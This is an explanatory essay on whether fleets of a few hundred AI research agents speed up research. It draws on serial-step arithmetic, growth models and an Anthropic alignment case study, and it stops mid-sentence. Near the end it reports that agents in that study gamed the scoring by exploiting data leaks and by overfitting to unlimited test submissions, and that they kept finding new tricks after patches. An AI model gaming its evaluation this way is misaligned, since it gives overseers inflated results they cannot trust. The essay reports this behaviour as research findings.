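# Whether a few hundred AI research agents speed up research

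## The question, and the arithmetic of adding researchers

An AI research agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can plan, write code, run experiments and act on the results. Many agents can run at once as copies of one model, all sharing the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. In 2025 and 2026, companies and universities put such agents to work on machine learning, mathematics and biology, using anywhere from one agent to about ten thousand.

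In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expected a leading AI company to be able to run about 200,000 copies of an AI agent in 2027. A university, a government institute or a small company might manage a few hundred. Suppose one of these smaller organizations can run 300 agents, each able to do the work of a capable researcher, while the leading company runs 200,000. Does the smaller organization gain much over a good human team of 10 to 50 people, and how far behind the leading company does it remain?

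The two answers can differ. On some problems, 300 agents do nearly as well as 200,000 but hardly better than 50 people. On others, 300 agents would almost certainly fail where 200,000 would probably succeed. Two formulas, simple enough for a pocket calculator, show which kind of problem it is.

### Why the number of copies is limited

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Even when the download is free, hardware limits how many copies can run at once, because each copy needs inference compute, the computing power used to run the agents. An agent that works day and night uses its share of a chip the whole time. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at 200,000 copies by setting aside 5% of a projected 10 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip), which comes to 2.5 H100-equivalents per copy. Smaller or slower models need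 less compute, but every copy still needs some.

Agents that study machine learning also need experiment compute, the computing power for the training runs and tests they order, which can cost more than running the agents themselves. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 at around $5 billion. About 10% of that went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

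If a laboratory has 100 chips available for experiments, and a typical experiment occupies one chip for eight hours, it can finish 300 experiments a day. With 300 agents, that is one result per agent per day. Another 3,000 agents would add no results. They could only put more thought into which 300 experiments to run, which has some value but falls far short of eleven times the research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who considered a company with 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Its first takeaway was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. Agents that prove theorems avoid most of this problem, while agents that do biology are limited by laboratory benches.

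### Three kinds of gain

Adding researchers can produce the same result sooner, a better result in the same time, or a result the team would not otherwise have reached. It is easy to report one of these as if it were another.

The speed-up is the time a specified human team needs to reach a result, divided by the time the same team with agents, or the agents alone, need to reach it. Kokotajlo and Lifland use much the same idea when they ask how many weeks of progress without AI equal one week with it. The comparison is meaningful only if both sides reach the same result to the same standard with the same experiment compute, and if the human team is one that somebody would plausibly assign to the job. Both times must run from the start of the work until someone has checked the answer.

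By that test, writing code 100 times faster speeds up research by much less than a factor of 100. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that it would make AI research as a whole about 5 times as fast, because the experiments still have to run and somebody still has to interpret them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to that forecast, gives a lower estimate of AI's effect before full automation. A factor of about two over a whole project seems a fair minimum for a meaningful speed-up, because anything smaller is hard to tell apart from the luck of starting with a good idea.

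When a fleet of agents gets a better result than a human team in the same time, the two should be compared by score rather than by time. If the fleet has the higher score after a week, nobody yet knows how long the team would have needed to match it, which could be another day or years. If the team would never have reached the result, the speed-up has no finite value, and the useful measure is the probability of success.

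### When serial steps set the pace

The arithmetic of getting the same result sooner comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967) argued against the fashion for building machines out of many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers executed managed data, and these had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. The remaining overhead would limit the machine to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing, however many processors shared the other work.

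Amdahl's paper contains no equation. The usual one appears in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, where Gustafson set out the argument two decades later in order to attack it. Suppose a job takes one researcher one unit of time. A share s of that time goes to serial steps, which cannot start until earlier work has finished, however many researchers there are. The remaining share, 1−s, divides evenly among N researchers. The job then takes s + (1−s)/N, and the speed-up over one researcher is 1/(s + (1−s)/N). As N grows, (1−s)/N approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s.

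| Workers | Speed-up if s = 10% | If s = 1% | If s = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 34 | 48 |
| 300 | 9.7 | 75 | 231 |
| 200,000 | 10 | 100 | 995 |

The large developer has 667 times as many agents as the small one, but it works only 3% faster if 10% of the work must be done in sequence, and a third faster if 1% must be. These serial steps limit both fleets, which keeps their speeds close. The difference becomes large only when the serial share drops below about a third of one percent, the point at which 300 agents reach half of the maximum speed-up.

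The same cap also limits how much faster agents can be than a team of people. At s = 10%, a team of 50 already gets most of the available speed-up, so 300 agents working at the same pace are only 1.15 times as fast. They are 1.8 times as fast as a team of 10. At s = 1%, they are 2.2 times as fast as 50 people and 8 times as fast as 10. A modest fleet, meaning tens to about a thousand agents, therefore needs problems that divide well before it clearly beats a team of 50, and on those same problems the giant fleet starts to be noticeably faster than the modest one.

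Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes the limits on parallel research as an important empirical question that has barely been studied. For a single project, a rough estimate of the serial share s is the length of the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, divided by the time one person would need for all the work. If a project would take one person ten years and includes a five-week training run that nobody can shorten, that run alone makes the serial share about 1%. If three such runs have to follow one another, the share is about 3%, and the ceiling on the speedup falls from roughly 100 to roughly 35.

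If a serial step consists of thinking or coding, an agent that works 30 times as fast as a person shortens it by that factor, and the table understates what agents can do. Working faster doesn't shorten training runs, cell cultures or committee decisions. A laboratory with 300 agents also waits as long as one with three for the slow steps in academic science that Blekhman lists in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*: legal agreements between universities over data, approvals for access to protected genomic data, hiring, visas, and peer reviews that can take years to complete.

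Gustafson objected that people rarely use a bigger machine to do the same job faster and instead take on a bigger job. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson and colleagues had three engineering simulations with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent. For such programs, Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors. The Sandia group enlarged the simulations to fill the machine and obtained speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. If run time stays fixed and serial steps take up 10 percent of it, 300 workers do 270 times as much work as one.

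More work on a simulation gives a finer grid and a better answer, but extra work in research helps only if it differs from the work already done. Trammell points out that a factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as much, while a second copy of the same paper is worth nothing. Even when the extra work is all different, its value can grow slowly. Suppose a team tries many variations of a method, whose quality follows a bell curve, and keeps the best. On average, the best of 50 tries is 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 300 is 2.9 above, and the best of 200,000 is 4.5 above. Each step up takes far more attempts than the last. The gain from 2.9 to 4.5 may well be worth the extra attempts when training a very large model, but that depends on the problem.

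### When one rare insight is enough

Some problems need little more than one good idea. If each attempt finds the idea with probability p, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^N. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses this expression for repeated attempts by a language model at one problem. It predicts a very different effect from adding researchers than Amdahl's law does.

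| Independent attempts | Chance of success if p = 1 in 100 | If p = 1 in 1,000 | If p = 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 200,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

If each attempt has probability p of producing an idea, a fleet needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. A modest fleet making 300 attempts therefore has at least a 95% chance of finding any idea that comes to an agent at least once in a hundred tries. For these ideas, it does very well compared with both a human team whose members have the same chance per attempt and the large developer, which can improve on its odds by at most 5 percentage points. For ideas that come once in 100,000 tries, the modest fleet has practically no chance, while the large one will probably succeed.

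N counts attempts, so a small actor can raise it by having each agent make more than one. If an attempt takes an hour, 300 agents make 200,000 attempts in 28 days, and the large developer is only about a month ahead. If an attempt takes a week, the same number of attempts takes almost 13 years. The large developer therefore has no competition only when the insight is rare and each attempt takes a long time. A small actor can also raise p by using specialists. A specialist with ten times an agent's chance per attempt is worth roughly ten agents, so 30 of them match 300 agents.

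Somebody also has to pick out the good idea from the bad ones. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) examined a small language model's 256 attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer found it for only 45%, a figure that hardly changed after the first 64 attempts. When the most common answer is wrong, more votes only reinforce the mistake. The formula for rare insights applies in full to scored problems, where a held-out test, a proof checker or some other program can grade any proposed solution. Without such a check, 300 agents give the human team the extra work of reading 300 proposals.

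### Why copies are not independent attempts

Three hundred human researchers have had different educations, while 300 copies of an AI model share the same training and may duplicate each other's work. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to work out quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), a thought experiment about companies with differently sized workforces, suggested that 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Economists represent such duplication, along with the difficulty of coordinating people, with a single exponent called the parallelization penalty.

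Repeated attempts by one model at a fixed problem are almost independent; Bay and Yearick estimated a correlation of only 0.0007 between them. But every copy has the same chance of solving a given problem, so if one copy has no chance, none of them do. Across many problems, the formula with the average p therefore gives an upper limit on the success rate, which levels off at the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

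Two examples show how much shared blind spots can lower the success rate. Suppose p averages 1% over a set of research problems, with a 10% chance per attempt on one problem in ten and no chance on the others. The simple formula gives a 95% success rate for 300 attempts. The true figure is 10%, because the fleet solves nearly all of the tractable tenth and none of the rest. A fleet of 200,000 solves the same 10%. Now suppose p averages 1 in 100,000, with a 1-in-1,000 chance on one problem in a hundred and no chance on the others. The success rate for the fleet of 300 barely changes, from 0.30% under the simple formula to 0.26%, but the rate for the fleet of 200,000 falls from 86% to 1%. In both examples, the shared blind spots reduce the large developer's success rate by at least as much as the small actor's, and in the second they remove nearly all of the gain that the formula predicted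 from the extra copies.

The calculation is different when copies pool their judgement, for instance by averaging forecasts or voting on which experiment to run next. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions about quantities that can only be estimated. For the typical model, about 91% of the variation in error came from the question and was shared by all of the model's answers to it. Thirty copies were worth about 1.1 independent ones, and the same formula gives 1.1 for 300 copies and for 200,000. Using a team of thirty instead of a single agent reduced error by a median of 1.7%, whereas the reduction would have been 74 to 79% if the answers had no shared error. Three rounds of debate brought the team members' answers much closer together but left the shared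 error unchanged. The models were fairly small and had extended reasoning switched off, so the exact figure may not apply to stronger agents. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the members make, whatever the size of the model.

Long research runs leave more room for chance. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started eight copies of one agent on the same programming-contest problem. The copies settled into five clusters of similar solutions, or "idea basins", and finished with scores between 68.3 and 100. The eight copies therefore produced roughly five approaches, and most runs kept refining the one they had found early. The team then compared ways of using the same amount of computing power across 13 research and engineering tasks. One long run averaged 0.47 on a common scale from 0 to 1. The best of four shorter, separate runs averaged 0.54, and four runs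 side by side should also finish in about a quarter of the time. A scheme that periodically started four branches from the best work so far, wiped their conversation histories, and continued with the winner averaged 0.78.

Letting the agents talk to each other throughout may undo part of this. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that interaction narrowed the range of ideas in groups of agents, and they attributed this more to the structure of the groups than to the models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), most of ten teams of agents converged on one type of training method partway through their run, and the work after that added only the last fifth of the improvement. Three teams kept exploring to the end.

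Some of the evidence that AI agents produce similar ideas is weaker than its reputation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different language models often give nearly the same answer to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that answers to the same request score as similar on the measure used even when their ideas differ, and that changing the prompt reliably produces more variety. Even so, 80% of the 750 metaphors about time in their own sample involved a river. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave one data set on immigration and social policy to two coding agents, 20 runs each. One agent matched the variety of methods that human research teams had used on the same data. The other tried about 53 statistical models per run, against 16 for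 a human team. Variety among known methods is easier to achieve, since a copy can work through a textbook's list. The study was not designed to test whether copies also differ in ideas that no textbook contains, which is harder to test.

Mixing models from several developers is a partial remedy for shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Fortuna and Bertalanič gained 6.6% by mixing five models of similar accuracy, but no mixture beat the best single model.

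The discount for converting 300 copies of a model into an equivalent number of people depends on the problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland needed a single discount for their forecast, and they "wildly guess" that the lack of diversity multiplies research speed by between 0.28 and 0.95. The discount can be close to zero for problems the model can solve when there is a good automatic check. If the model lacks the decisive idea, one person with different training may add more than increasing the number of copies from 300 to 200,000.

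### What to ask about a fleet of agents

Anyone who reads that a fleet of agents has sped up research can put four questions to the claim.

- What was the comparison? A useful answer names the people, their number and skill, and the computing power they had. A single agent with the same total of agent-hours (one agent-hour is one agent running for one hour) makes a good second comparison, because it separates the effect of numbers from the effect of effort.
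- What was the score, and who or what did the grading? If people had to check the results by hand, their hours belong on the clock.
- How long was the longest experiment? No number of agents can finish sooner than that, and if several long experiments had to follow one another, their lengths add up.
- What did everything cost in total? Inference compute, experiment compute and the time of the people who set up the work and checked it all count, as do the failed runs. A small actor has to weigh that sum against the salaries of the 10 to 50 researchers it could have hired.

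## What growth models imply for a few hundred copies

The parallelization penalty is part of a growth model that AI forecasters borrowed from economists. The model is crude, but forecasters can use it to estimate how much 300 more agents would speed up research and to see which unknowns that estimate depends on.

### The standard model

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a common version, which comes down to two equations:

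dA/dt = a · R^λ · A^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. L is research labour, counted in people or equally able agents, and C is experiment compute. R combines the two into research input, and α (between 0 and 1) sets the weight of labour against compute. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and a is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent λ sets the parallelization penalty. N times the research input gives N^λ times the output per unit of time, so a lower λ means a heavier penalty. Doubling the input doubles the output if λ = 1 and raises it by 41% if λ = 0.5.

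Suppose first that experiments cost almost nothing, so that only labour matters (α = 1). A team of 20 people that adds 300 equally able agents has 320 researchers, or 16 times the labour. Adding 200,000 agents to the same team gives about 10,000 times the labour.

| λ | Output with 300 agents | Output with 200,000 agents | Large fleet's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2.3 times | 16 times | 7 times |
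| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 25 times |
| 0.6 | 5.3 times | 250 times | 48 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 125 times |

A team of 50 gains less, because adding 300 agents multiplies its labour by only seven. Its output rises by a factor of 2.6 at λ = 0.5 and 1.8 at λ = 0.3. The second figure is below the factor of two that makes a speed-up worth reporting.

These figures are also speed-ups in time, as long as the fleet stays the same size. The term A^(1−β) is the same for both teams at every level of technology, so it cancels in the ratio of their times. At λ = 0.5, the larger team reaches any given level in a quarter of the time, whatever β is.

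The large fleet does far better under a power law than under Amdahl's law, where a 1% serial share made it only a third faster than the small one. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in researchers multiplies output by the same factor, so output has no ceiling.

### Fleets that grow by their own work

Most writing that uses these equations is about whether AI systems that improve AI would make progress ever faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to explain when this would happen. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips, so the first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months for it, the doubling after that takes four and a half, and progress slows. If the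 next doubling takes only three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and progress accelerates.

If the model leaves out compute, research accelerates only if r = λ/β exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, examined past progress in three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty ranges for two of the areas include values below 1.

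An actor with 300 copies of a downloaded model is mostly outside this loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency improvements to population growth for AI labour. Without such improvements, the number of automated researchers is fixed, and a fixed number cannot sustain exponential growth. The actor still gets its fourfold speed-up, but its progress slows as ideas get harder to find, just as the human team's does. If somebody publishes a method that halves the compute needed to run the model, the actor can run 600 copies and, at λ = 0.5, its pace rises by another 39%.

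### How little anyone knows about λ

The small fleet's result ranges from 2.3 to 8 depending on λ, whose value is uncertain. Forethought uses 0.6 in its paper on the size of an intelligence explosion and says in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence for the parameter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 and calls λ difficult to estimate for the economy as a whole.

Growth data mostly reveal the ratio λ/β, not λ itself. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate g, technology in the model eventually grows at the rate λg/β. A world with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4 therefore has the same long-run growth as one with λ = 1 and β = 0.8. But adding 300 agents to the team of 20 multiplies output by 4 in the first world and by 16 in the second. The ratio provides much of what is needed to forecast an intelligence explosion, but deciding whether to rent chips for 300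 agents requires knowing λ.

Attempts to estimate λ and β separately can give strange answers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and gets λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that researchers help one another more than they duplicate one another's work, so that 16 times the labour yields nearly 50 times the output. That is hard to believe of 300 copies of one model.

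Chan and colleagues themselves give reasons to distrust the fit. Computing power grew alongside the research workforce in those years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. The count of researchers includes only people who published papers in a field, so it misses useful work done in neighboring fields. Ho and Whitfill also warn against applying the model far outside the range of the data, which is a much bigger problem for 200,000 copies than for 300.

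For the team of 20, values of λ from 0.4 to 0.75 give a gain of 3 to 8 times. The model alone can't narrow that range, which also assumes that experiments take no time or compute.

### When experiments run short

In the second equation, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. Whether real laboratories can do this depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs will increase its compute per researcher by σ%.

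When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and thinking carefully about which experiments to run can replace many of them. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have to wait for chips. The general formula is R = [α·L^ρ + (1−α)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ and L and C are multiples of their starting levels. It reduces to the earlier equation at σ = 1.

The next table keeps experiment compute at whatever the original 20 people had, with λ = 0.5 and equal weights for labour and compute.

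| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 300 agents | Output with 200,000 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments are free | 4 times | 100 times |
| σ = 2 | 2.5 times | 50 times |
| σ = 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.37 times | 1.41 times |
| σ close to 0 | no gain | no gain |

At σ = 0.5, the 300 agents get almost all the gain that labour alone can provide. They catch up with the large fleet because a shortage of experiments limits both. A real large developer would add chips as well as agents, and at this σ its advantage would come from the chips.

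In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between researchers and compute as prices changed from 2014 to 2024. When they measured compute in raw operations, σ was about 2.6, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. When they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was about zero, which would make the two near-perfect complements. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the data cover only four companies and involve a good deal of guesswork about wages and research compute. The gap between them is still informative, because which estimate applies depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

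A small actor can't afford the experiments needed to find out what works in the largest training runs, and 300 agents won't change that. But it can choose to study small models, or ways of adapting a finished one. It can then run many experiments on modest hardware and may be closer to the favourable rows of the table.

AI researchers seem to think they could get by with less compute. Forethought cites *AI 2027* interviews in which they expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If that answer is extended to a sixteenth, 320 researchers sharing the chips of 20 would each work at a little over half speed. Together they would produce almost nine times as much as the 20, before any loss to duplication. The σ = 1 row gives only four times as much before the same loss. However, the interviewees were guessing about a situation they had not worked in.

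### Thinking faster or having more copies

So far each agent has worked at human speed. Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland's thought experiment about slow corporations focuses on speed by comparing three AI companies. The ordinary company has about 4,000 researchers. The slow company has a fifth as many, none of them above the median, and one-fiftieth of the time, but similar total compute. The automated company has 200,000 copies of the best human researcher, each working 50 times as fast as a person.

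Most people expect the slow company to do terribly, and in the thought experiment the ordinary company has at least a tenfold advantage over it. The step from the ordinary company to the automated one is at least as large in speed as the step from slow to ordinary, and larger in numbers. Anyone who expects the first step to matter should therefore expect much the same of the second, unless returns happen to flatten suddenly at the level of today's companies. The best guess is that the automated company would progress about 20 times as fast.

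One objection is that the comparison is unfair to the slow company. Existing methods suit the present mix of people, time and chips, and an ordinary large training run would not finish in the slow company's allotted week. A company that had always worked under such limits would have developed methods to fit them. The same mismatch applies to an institute that acquires 300 fast agents overnight, because its review meetings and approval procedures will still be built for 20 people.

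In the discussion, a defender of the argument proposed a parallelization penalty of λ = 0.4, about the harshest value they had heard of, which they recalled loosely from studies of software engineering. At that value, 50 times as many workers are worth only a fivefold increase in thinking speed, but the automated company also gets a 50-fold increase in thinking speed directly. That increase avoids the penalty because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate other people's work or need more colleagues to read the results.

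Forethought makes the same distinction in a rough calculation for a company that replaces each researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the extra copies multiply the pace of software progress by 2.8 and the extra speed multiplies it by 5.5, for a combined factor of 15.

The same formula can compare 300 agents at 30 times human speed with the 20 people they replace, on the same experiment compute. The larger number of workers contributes a factor of about 2.3 and their speed a factor of 5.5, for a total of about 12. For 200,000 equally fast agents, the total is about 87. Speed accounts for most of the small fleet's gain over people, but it doesn't narrow the large developer's lead, which is about sevenfold with or without it. These totals assume σ = 1. If experiments can't be made smaller or faster, the agents will spend most of their time waiting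 for results.

The five researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 considered the same company with 30 fast copies of each employee. They expected overall AI progress to be between 2 and 20 times as fast. The most cautious thought three years of progress would take two, while the most optimistic thought 60 years would take three. One pointed out that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Another doubted that the work would divide neatly, since more engineers would also produce more code for everyone to review.

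Their answers imply strongly diminishing returns. If 900 times the thinking makes a company 2 to 20 times as fast, its speed grows as the amount of thinking raised to a power between 0.10 and 0.44. With the same exponents, the small team's 16-fold increase in labour would make it 1.3 to 3.4 times as fast. Even that may be too high, because the team's increase comes entirely from greater numbers, while part of the company's 900-fold increase came from faster thinking.

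On the other hand, several remarks in the interviews favour small actors. Coding time usually limits small experiments, and agents shorten it. One researcher said that a shortage of talent holds back fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) more than a shortage of compute does. Another cautioned that some techniques work only at large scale, so even many small experiments may miss them. All five researchers came from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress.

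### Trammell's ceiling

Every version of the model in which labour can substitute for compute allows progress to become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers join. Trammell finds this implausible. A robot factory won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many engineers it hires. Somebody has to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds, and this takes time with today's tools.

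Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide a problem, work on the parts at the same time, coordinate, and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory floor would count, since engineers could test many changes in parallel. Software for running teams of agents also counts. Effective research input is then the smaller of the available research input and the amount that current methods can use, so any excess adds nothing until the methods improve.

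When AI automates its own research, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research input, the standard results still hold. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general, progress becomes explosive later than the standard model predicts. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

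Trammell attributes the ceiling in AI research to the serial steps in training runs and to the need for researchers to coordinate, by making plans that don't overlap and learning from each other's results. Coordination should be easier for agents than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time rise in the ceiling, after which raising it further will be slow.

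A fleet of 300 agents may never reach the ceiling. The next table applies illustrative ceilings to the team of 20, assuming λ = 0.5 and free experiments.

| Most researchers that the project can absorb | Output with 300 agents | Output with 200,000 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 | 4 times | 7 times |
| 10,000 | 4 times | 22 times |
| No ceiling | 4 times | 100 times |

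A ceiling of 1,000 agents doesn't affect the small fleet, but it cuts the large fleet's lead from 25 times to less than two. Which of Trammell's outcomes holds then makes no difference to an actor that stays at 300 agents. If the ceiling is 100, most of the 300 agents are wasted on that project, and better coordination would help more than additional chips. The small actor could also split its fleet among several projects, which would produce more research without finishing any one project sooner.

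Nobody knows how many agents can work together before adding more stops helping. Trammell thinks that, historically, a shortage of researchers has usually limited research more than difficulty organizing them, which suggests that agents could work usefully in groups of the size that people already manage. But poor coordination can waste the work of even a few agents. In one experiment in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), three agents without assigned tasks all wrote the same feature, and none of the three versions improved the program. Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents mostly repeat work.

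Similar minds, such as the hundred Einsteins, probably lower the ceiling, and Trammell considers the lack of variety among today's copies a severe limitation. This limitation may not be permanent, because developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a human brain. Trammell expects that further training will eventually make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams.

### Better judgement in each copy

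The ceiling limits how many researchers can work at once, but not how good each one is. Trammell accepts that AI could also speed up research if each copy had better judgement, which AI forecasters call research taste. An agent that picks the right experiment on the third try instead of the thirtieth saves time and compute without requiring more coordination.

Forethought's model of an intelligence explosion treats better judgement as equivalent to more copies. Forethought estimates, from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, that doubling the effective compute used to train a model (the compute adjusted for better algorithms) is worth about as much as quadrupling the number of copies. It also estimates that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, so each copy of a model one year newer would be worth about 100 copies of the older one. At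 that rate, 300 copies of next year's model would match 30,000 of this year's, and a lead of about 17 months would make up for the difference between 300 copies and 200,000.

Forethought has little confidence in its specific numbers, and this conversion is among the more speculative. It may undervalue good judgement. Chan and colleagues note that an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case no number of extra copies could make up for lower quality on the hardest problems.

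If this conversion is roughly right, it also means that 300 copies of a year-old model do the work of three copies of a current one. An actor that can afford either more copies of an old model or fewer copies of a better one should usually choose the better model.

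## Nine agents on one alignment problem

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents and two human researchers the same problem. It came from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents' final score was four times as high as the researchers'. The two groups differed in more than size, so the ratio needs careful interpretation.

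### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) proposed studying this situation in miniature with two language models. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and labels examples, making some mistakes. A larger model then trains on those labels. Ideally, the larger model doesn't copy the mistakes, because it already knows a good deal about the task and needs the labels only to learn which question to answer.

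The score for this is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the large model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 missing points, for a PGR of 0.23. A student that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97, and one that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

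When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. Simple training on the weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, when the task was to predict which of several chatbot answers people would prefer. Wen and colleagues gave their agents this harder kind of task.

### What the agents had to work with

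The teacher was an open-weight Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with four billion. The models were small enough that a fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each working in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which the researchers had removed the correct labels. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code through a common store, and submit predictions as often as they liked to a remote server that returned a PGR score.

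The agents chose their own steps. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence of planning, coding and training made the results worse, because it led agents to start full training runs before checking with a small test that an idea made sense.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents received the code for these methods and worked for five more days (Anthropic, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). They reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, at a total cost of about $18,000 including the training runs, or $22 per agent-hour.

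### Tuning against inventing

Seven days and five days are close enough that the gain was in quality, and the experiment gives no speed-up in time.

If the researchers kept to eight-hour days, they also worked fewer hours than the agents, about 112 hours or a seventh of the agents' total. The difference in cost is small. Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour in a later study, and at that rate $18,000 would pay for 120 hours of work but no computing power for experiments.

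A bigger problem is that the researchers and the agents had different jobs. The researchers were tuning other people's published methods to establish a baseline, while the agents could invent any method they liked and started with the researchers' results. So 0.23 is better understood as the agents' starting point than as the best that two people could do in a week.

The agents' figure also somewhat overstates how well they did. They had unlimited submissions, so they were partly practicing on the test set, and the best of many noisy scores tends to owe something to luck. Some agents also exploited flaws in the scoring, for example by finding patterns in the data that revealed answers without the teacher's help. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

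A follow-up in August 2026 involved more people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small models out of ten common failings, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This is the same study as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Most of its teams settled on one type of method partway through. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the failings, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

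But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the scores, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failings, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, which isn't surprising since nobody had a chance to debug the methods.

The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which human idea they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six human ideas closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. Both methods worked mainly by training the model to answer under pressure as it would have answered without pressure.

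### How one of the methods works

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods that the nine agents found, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93. One of them, which the agents called Overlap Density, scored 0.75. It decides which of the teacher's labels to trust:

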